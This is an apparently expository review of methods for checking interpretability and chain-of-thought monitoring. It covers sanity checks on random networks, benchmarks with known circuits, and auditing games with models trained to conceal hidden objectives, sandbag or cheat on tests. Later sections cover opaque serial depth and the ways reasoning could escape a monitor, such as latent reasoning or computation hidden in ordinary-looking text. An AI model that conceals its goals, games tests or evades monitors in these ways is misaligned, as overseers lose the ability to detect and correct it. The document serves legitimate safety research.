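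Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to an open reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems. The sentences that mattered most, which they call thought anchors, tended to set out a plan or express doubt about earlier work and change direction. Sentences that carried out a calculation usually mattered less, although they made up much of the text. A reader with time to check only part of a long chain of thought could start with its plans and changes of direction.

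The researchers then looked for signs of these sentences in the model's attention. They averaged each head's attention over whole sentences to get a map with one row and one column per sentence. In most heads, attention was fairly spread out over earlier sentences, but in some, which they call receiver heads, many later sentences attended to the same few earlier ones. These earlier sentences appear as vertical stripes in the map. The stripes tended to fall on sentences containing plans, expressions of doubt or checks of a result, and less often on calculations.

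A sentence can produce a stripe without the model using it, as happens with attention sinks. The team therefore also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This shows which later sentences depend on the blocked one, whereas resampling measures a sentence's effect on the final answer. The two measurements can disagree because blocking attention keeps the later text fixed, while resampling lets the model write something new.

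Resampling takes a lot of compute. A text with 150 sentences requires 15,000 continuations if researchers generate 100 for each sentence. Researchers also can't use it to find an influence that the model never writes down. A hint in the prompt, for example, is present for every continuation, so comparing sentences won't show that it pushed all the continuations towards the same answer. To detect that, a researcher has to remove the hint from the prompt, as in the hint test.

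## Tests in which the right answer is known

The disputes over written reasoning are hard to settle because nobody knows how the models in those experiments chose their answers. An explanation can be convincing and survive several interventions, but nobody can check whether it is correct. Researchers therefore also test their methods on networks for which they already know the right answer. They can use a network that has learned nothing, so any account of what it learned must be false. They can also build a network that follows an algorithm they chose, or train a language model to have a hidden habit and see whether investigators find it.

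### Networks that have learned nothing

An early and influential test of this kind concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warned against judging these maps by eye and proposed two checks. In the first, they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from output to input. In the second, they trained a classifier on randomly labeled images, so that it could not learn what distinguishes the classes. In both cases, a map that explains what the classifier learned should change.

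Many methods failed these checks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes maps for a picture of a bird as the network's weights became random. Maps based on gradients alone changed a great deal, but maps that multiply the gradient by the image kept showing the bird's outline, presumably because the image itself is part of the calculation. Many methods also produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network whose digit predictions were no better than chance. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failures to edge detection, which can draw a convincing outline without a network or training data. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

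Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature. To score a description, they showed the language model texts with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding.

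A random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, and its layers may preserve enough of the differences between these vectors for an autoencoder to learn features for particular words. Heap and colleagues looked for such features by measuring how widely each one spread its activation over different tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds to a single token has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an H of 3. H rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Autoencoders therefore did find something different in trained models, but the usual scores did not reflect it. The scores separated trained from random networks better in small models, and earlier work on chess games found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in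 random ones. The result is a reason to distrust the scores, not to conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In some versions, they fixed either the feature directions or the weights that determine when each feature activates at their random starting values. In a softer version, the directions could move, but not far. Their summary figures show how little this changed the standard scores:

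| What the score measures | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features predict a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The softer version is only partly random, because each direction could move until its cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction of length 1 that has moved this far has a learned part of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The autoencoder could therefore learn a good deal, but the scores barely reflect how much more a fully trained one has learned.

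### A statistical remedy

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 1,000 places at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness and a worse one. Correcting for repeated tests removes chance findings, but a probe may succeed on a random network because the activations contain usable information even without training. For example, if each word has its own random vector, a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews.

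The paper therefore proposes to compare the trained network with random ones:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, T.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights, apply the same method to each, and record their scores.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A low value means an untrained network would rarely give such a good result. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

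The comparison changed the conclusions of three probing experiments, each with 100 random copies:

| What the probe predicted | Model | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer did better | No layer was reliably better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Every layer did better | Only middle layers were reliably better |
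| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Even the input embeddings did much better | The last layers were clearly better |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, although that advantage never became reliable. The choice of random network also determines what the comparison can show. In the experiment on places, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, so the comparison isolated what the layers added. Randomising the embeddings as well would have shown what the whole model had learned.

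Researchers can apply this idea without retraining a large model, by shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations at the layer they are studying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting how much an explanation varies with the data, the random seed and the analysis. The paper argues against relying on better methods to fix these failures one at a time, because many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that each subfield has had to rediscover. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

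Comparing a trained network with random copies cannot show which of two explanations of the trained network is right. If either of two heads could supply the answer alone, a circuit with the first and a circuit with the second would both beat a random network. The paper describes this as a deeper problem than false discoveries. To find out whether a method can identify the right mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know.

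### Networks with a known mechanism

The simplest of these tests uses no language model. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each consisting of 100 numbers, by adding together features from a list of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. As in real text, a few features were common and most were rare. Four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 features to learn, all reproduced 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features on every input, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others recovered only three of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well with the wrong features.

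Researchers can also build a transformer around a chosen algorithm. A compiler called Tracr translates a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know which component performs each step. However, compiled weights look unlike those that training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by training new transformers to follow the same steps as the compiled ones. Training repeatedly copies an activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and rewards the network for responding as the original program would. The collection contains 85 such transformers and one that follows a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit.

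*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a model of this last kind and four ordinary language models. Its first set of tests compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between components, and the researchers keep the highest-ranked ones and ablate the rest. They put the circuit's logit difference on a scale like the one for activation patching, where 0 is the result with everything ablated and 1 is the result for the full network. They repeat this for circuits ranging from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them and calculate the average distance from 1, so a perfect score is 0.

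For the specially trained model they could check the answer directly. They calculated AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, for which 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for several methods on the indirect-object task:

| How the method ranks connections | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance from 1 (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B: distance from 1 (lower is better) |
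|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimating the effect of patching from gradients (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, averaged over steps between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP, averaged over steps between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
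| Similarity between one component's output and the next one's input | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Across all tasks, Mueller and colleagues recommend the version of EAP that averages over steps between two inputs. But on the known circuit, this version tied for sixth of ten methods with the similarity method, which did far worse on the ordinary models. Patching each connection separately, the most direct method, was the best on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the known circuit. The researchers suggest that it did poorly on the known circuit because it was too slow to run on as many examples and because it cannot detect the effect of several connections failing together.

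The faithfulness score measures whether the selected connections are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, but an incomplete circuit can score well, as Wang and colleagues' circuit had already shown. The score also favours methods that choose connections using the same kind of ablation used to score them. The known-circuit column covers a single, specially trained model, so a small lead there is weak evidence about larger models. The benchmark gives good reason to prefer gradient estimates to random or similarity-based rankings, but its ordering of the leading methods is much less reliable.

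Researchers use a second set of tests to find where a model stores one step of a hypothesised algorithm. One hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, while 30 + 47 does not. If researchers have found the features that represent the carry, copying their values from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

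Distributed alignment search did best overall, but it had an advantage because it uses the hypothesised algorithm to learn the best directions. On science questions for schoolchildren, for example, it located the position of the right option in Gemma-2 2B with an average accuracy of 76 per cent across layers, compared with 63 per cent for individual neurons, 54 per cent for sparse autoencoder features and 43 per cent for the whole activation. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features was fairer because the researchers selected both with the same supervised procedure, and the features still did no better than the neurons.

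Every method did badly on the carry. Even in the best layer, the highest score for Llama 3.1 8B was 65 per cent, and the results for Gemma-2 2B were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues note that these models may not contain a carry step at all. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds with parallel estimates instead of the method taught in schools. Because the algorithm these models use is unknown, a low score could mean either that the methods failed or that the hypothesis was wrong.

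### Checking the measures of faithfulness

Measures of faithfulness need the same kind of check, because different measures often disagree about the same explanation. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed a standard called diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

If a measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations of the same prediction first in 80 of 100 pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.8. A measure that ranks pairs at random would get about 0.5.

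It is hard to obtain pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates them by editing facts stored in the model. For example, if a model says Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, a faithful explanation should give that reason, and one based on how many albums she has sold would be unfaithful. If researchers change what the model has stored about her, they also change which explanation is right, so a good measure should change its ranking too. This works only if the edit replaces the old fact, because if the model keeps both and uses the old one, the supposedly faithful explanation is false.

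*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) relies on human experts instead. They read chains of thought from four language models and labelled over 300 as unfaithful. For each, they recorded whether the model had justified an answer it had already reached or had written steps that did not properly support its answer, and they marked the steps responsible where they could. Expert labels cover more natural reasoning than edited facts do. But experts who read only the text can judge little more than its plausibility, so a measure that agrees with them may still miss reasoning that is plausible but unfaithful.

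### Auditing games

Researchers can also give a language model a hidden behaviour and ask investigators to find it. For a game in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and to conceal this when questioned. Four human teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

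Such games require many experts, who cannot play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and others from 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, some by showing them good evasive replies and others by penalising confessions as well.

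The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most tests it also had one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, 35.5 per cent of audits succeeded. The best white-box tools helped only with some models, while the three best tools overall were black-box. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

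- The first had the model continue raw text instead of answering a user, with a success rate of 58.0 per cent.
- The next had it write the user's messages, with a rate of 53.2 per cent.
- The last supplied the opening words of its reply, with a rate of 51.6 per cent.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone | Result when the model continued raw text |
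|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive examples | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Evasive examples | Almost none | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Part of the best tool's success comes from the way the researchers built the models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce those documents when it continues raw text. If the behaviour had arisen in ordinary training, there would be no such documents to reproduce.

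White-box tools did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a user discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with the best black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the agent discover this. The agent found the behaviour by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

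The agent was often the weak point. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A tool meant to make models more honest led several to admit to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate with the tool fell to 22.3 per cent. A more capable investigator might therefore get more from the same white-box tools. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model.

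### What white-box tools add

An audit with a white-box tool can succeed because the investigator asks better questions, rather than because of the tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and describe an experiment designed to remove it. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The prompt lists ten facts, but the rule might use only three, such as weak oversight, disabled logging and a high risk score.

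Some copies learned to state their true rule, and others learned to give a false one based on unrelated facts. The remaining copies had no training in explanations. An AI investigator saw ten cases with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers in new cases. When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for the reason worked at least as well as any white-box method. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

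Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I measures how much a tool's output reveals about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what an investigator already knows from the case itself, the cases seen earlier and the model's explanation. If I is 0.02, the output can improve the investigator's prediction by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already stated its rule, the output reveals almost nothing new, and even a perfect reading of the activations can hardly improve the prediction.

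Further analysis suggested that most tools failed because their outputs mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt and what values those facts had. In these models, the information that was easy to read mostly did not determine the answer. Gradients, in contrast, followed the facts that changed the decision. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only small improvements.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

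All these audits concern behaviours that somebody planted on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because training on a narrow task changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. In earlier work, researchers identified what some models had been fine-tuned on by comparing activations before and after. A fault that emerges gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely, and the investigator may have no earlier version of the model to compare with.

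One response is to make the planted behaviours harder to find. Across all tools, the success rate in AuditBench fell from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind best resembles a future system with a real fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports this with audits of 163 models that had planted biases in clinical tasks. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that more readily described their biases (a correlation of 0.79). Benchmarks should therefore report how readily their models describe planted behaviours, because the success rate of a black-box method depends heavily on it.

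Zhong and colleagues reply that a tool that cannot recover a simple rule from a small model is unlikely to solve a harder problem in a large one, so failure in an easy setting is informative even if success is not. This inference is fair for a method that should work on any behaviour, but weaker for sparse autoencoders, because the ones in *Pando* came from a public collection made before the researchers planted their rules. These autoencoders may have no specific feature for an arbitrary rule about logging and risk scores, whereas they might have one for a fault that developed in ordinary training. Planted behaviours could therefore be too easy for some tools and too hard for others. To measure these effects, researchers would need a collection of naturally occurring faults whose causes they had already established by other means.

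## What theory says about explanations and unwritten computation

A researcher who tests a method on a network with a known mechanism assumes there is one correct explanation to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption on networks small enough to search nearly all the candidate explanations. The paper calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters.

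### Two circuits for XOR

Their main example is XOR, a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. A made-up network with four hidden neurons can compute it in two ways:

| A | B | h₁ = ReLU(A − B) | h₂ = ReLU(B − A) | h₃ = A + B | h₄ = ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
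| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The network calculates

y = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄)

and answers 1 if y is above ¼. If a researcher removes h₃ and h₄, y is ½ in the two middle rows and 0 in the others, so every answer is still right. The same is true after removing h₁ and h₂ instead. One circuit looks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". The other counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are.

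The meaning of a single neuron can be ambiguous too. The neuron h₃ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes "A or B" if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and "A and B" if only 2 does. The rest of a circuit rules out some readings but often leaves many.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and ran every possible part of it as a separate network. They found 85 parts that gave perfect answers, with an average of 536 ways to assign logic gates to the neurons in each. They also chose two algorithms in advance, searched for places where the network might carry them out, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

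Toy networks that learned up to four functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so the toy result may not fully carry over to them. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence that the problem persists, reporting structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

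Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three small language models on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France") to the right one ("Paris"). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

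These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so if the model only slightly preferred "Paris", half the group might be enough to change the answer to "France". Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more confident), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

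Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motion. Controlling a network, however, takes more than predicting its output. Either XOR circuit predicts the network's answers, but disabling h₁ and h₂ does not stop the network from computing XOR. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to account for whatever it leaves out. Under this standard, an explanation of the XOR network would have to include both circuits.

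### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Causal abstraction is the theory behind distributed alignment search, one of the methods researchers used to look for the carried 1 in two-digit sums. The swap in that test relies on a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, which turns an activation into a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers should stand for a variable in the algorithm, such as the carry. The researcher copies the numbers for that variable from one input's list into another's, then uses φ⁻¹ to turn the altered list back into an activation before the network finishes running.

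Researchers usually require φ to be linear, so that each variable corresponds to directions in activation space, but the theory also allows nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it if φ is unrestricted. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output.

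In outline, φ can then act as a large lookup table. Since the activation identifies the input, φ can compute the algorithm's value for that input and write it in the chosen place. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can look up an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires, so the test succeeds whatever the network was doing.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the two names. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights got perfect scores for matching the algorithm, even though they couldn't do the task. The map and its inverse must have done most of the computation.

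### Restricting the maps or testing predictions

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This result fits the intuition that linear maps find what the model has learned, which Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot justify formally.

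The restriction to linear maps also has drawbacks. There is evidence that models store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss these. Linear maps can produce false findings too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. A more flexible map made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

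*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but argues that not every such match explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose we explain a child's answers by saying that the child judges whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two judgments agree. The child should then still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If not, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

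The flexible maps would have failed this standard. They worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on new names. The result of such a test therefore depends heavily on which new cases are chosen.

Success on new cases is still not enough to show that neurons carry specific information. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero in the small model Qwen3-0.6B reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities, and by 24 per cent on questions Yavuz had not used to choose the neurons. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same every time. There was therefore no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

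### How many steps fit between two tokens

Theory gives firmer limits on how much a model can compute without writing anything. In a transformer, information can move up to the next layer and across to later positions, but not back down. A 60-layer model can therefore apply at most 60 layers in a row before choosing a token. The model feeds each token back into its first layer, so writing 1,000 tokens lets it apply up to 60,000 layers in a row.

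Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but this doesn't help when every step needs the result of the one before. Some tasks are less sequential than they look. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in a row, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds. Computer scientists measure how sequential a task is by its circuit depth, the smallest number of rounds of simple operations needed to compute a function when many operations can run at once.

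*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) reviews theoretical results on what transformers can compute. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others proved that a transformer of fixed depth corresponds to a circuit whose depth stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, depending on the assumptions. Such circuits probably can't solve every problem that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in reasonable time. For example, they probably can't plan a series of actions with uncertain outcomes, though the proof relies on widely believed conjectures. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that written steps make a transformer strictly more powerful.

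These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular model could plan a particular theft without writing anything down.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, turned the limit into a number that researchers can calculate for a real model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next. For the part of a system that computes a function f between readable points, it is

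depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

C can be any circuit of reasonable size that computes f. Without the size limit, a table listing the answer to every input would count as a shallow circuit.

A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output shows how the counting works. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two operations. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies ReLU, which takes four more. The output multiplies and adds four numbers in two rounds, which takes another three and brings the total to nine.

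Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated circuit depths for Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length, ranging from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the largest model's depth. These figures are upper bounds, because nobody can check every possible circuit for a shallower one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for standard transformers:

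depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream vector, and S is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

### Loops and latent reasoning

A designer can increase this depth without adding weights. In a looped or recurrent-depth transformer, the vectors pass through the same layers several times before the model chooses a token. If the 60-layer model goes through its layers eight times for each token, it performs 480 layer steps in a row, and its depth by the formula rises to about 41,280. Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. They also mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may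 use a loop.

Looping a model's layers does not automatically make it more opaque, because two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. But a developer can easily add passes, and some designs let the number of passes vary from one input to the next.

In latent reasoning designs such as Meta's COCONUT, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The vector can hold much more information than one word, but a person can't read it directly. A thousand such steps in a 60-layer model pass through 60,000 layers in sequence, as many as writing a thousand tokens would, but they produce no text.

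| Design, with 60 layers | Most layer steps in a row without readable text |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 60 |
| The same layers, looped eight times per token | 480 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 60,000 |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps updating | No limit set by the design |

All these figures depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them in rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

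Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that developers can apply before training. A point in the computation counts as readable under three conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, before any later training.
- The developers have not added outputs whose meaning did not come from that early training.
- They have not changed the model so that it treats those outputs as some other kind of data.

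The rule doesn't take ordinary reinforcement learning into account, even if it makes the chain of thought unintelligible. A model that ended up reasoning in gibberish would therefore keep its low depth score. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation so that the measure doesn't require a finished model, and they recommend testing monitorability directly as well. They also found cases in which the score is misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has a high depth because of long chains of very small calculations. They consider this a flaw in their definition.

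### Do hard tasks force reasoning into readable text?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a group of about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, used the limit on unwritten steps to argue that monitoring a model's reasoning can make it safer. Their argument has five premises:

1. A transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes a token.
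2. Some tasks need more steps than that.
3. On those tasks, the model must keep intermediate results in its written text.
4. People can understand what it writes there.
5. The most dangerous actions are tasks of this kind.

If all five hold, a monitor that reads the text has a good chance of noticing a dangerous plan. Korbak and colleagues do not claim this is guaranteed, and they raise several of the objections below themselves.

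Standard transformers can do only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass, but designs with latent reasoning can remove this limit. Even a standard transformer may start well below its limit. Sheffield and colleagues cite a training method that teaches a model to do several steps in a single pass instead of writing them out. This shortens the readable text without changing the maximum depth.

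Some tasks very likely exceed the limit, but nobody knows the minimum depth of a task such as planning a cyberattack. Researchers therefore have to remove the chain of thought and see whether the model fails, as Xin's models did on long series of box swaps.

The third premise follows from the first two, but it guarantees only that some intermediate results appear in the text. For example, an agent might need hundreds of written steps to design a program but none to decide to include a security flaw in it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures whether the text includes all the reasoning behind the output (coverage) separately from whether a person can follow it (legibility). *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors can miss what influenced an answer even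 when the model needed its written reasoning to reach that answer.

People may also be unable to read text that a model needs. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words much as people do, because they first learned to predict human writing. But with enough reinforcement learning, the words could drift away from their usual meanings. Puduppully and colleagues, for example, trained small models that still benefited from shuffled solutions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a transformer can in principle hide a computation in ordinary-looking text without leaving a detectable trace. They expect that developers who deliberately trained a model to do this would eventually succeed.

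The fifth premise is the least certain. Stealing a model's weights unnoticed probably takes a lot of planning, but an agent with access to a company's database could delete it with one short command. The limit on unwritten steps doesn't protect against harmful acts this easy, and such acts will become more common as people give AI systems more authority.

When a model can carry out an act without writing down its reasoning, a monitor has to rely on the model's tendency to write it down anyway. Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from this tendency and how much from models needing to write their reasoning down. The tendency is easier to lose than the need, since a penalty for long chains of thought could weaken the tendency without any change to the architecture.

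## Evidence from deployed frontier models

A developer can measure whether its models' written reasoning still contains the information a monitor needs. OpenAI has done this for successive models since December 2025. The first results were encouraging, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessor and had much more control over its reasoning text.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

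OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a suite of 13 evaluations, and Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, explain how they work. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. To score the monitor, the researchers need to know the right answer, which they obtain in three ways:

- In an intervention evaluation, they change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and check whether the model's answers shift. If they do, the monitor should find signs of the influence.
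- In a process evaluation, they use problems that have only a few known solutions. One physics question about the speed of a muon has three, each based on particular results from relativity. When the model gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of these solutions in the text.
- In an outcome-property evaluation, they choose tasks where the result settles the matter. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes all the tests, the model must have cheated.

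The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Its score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

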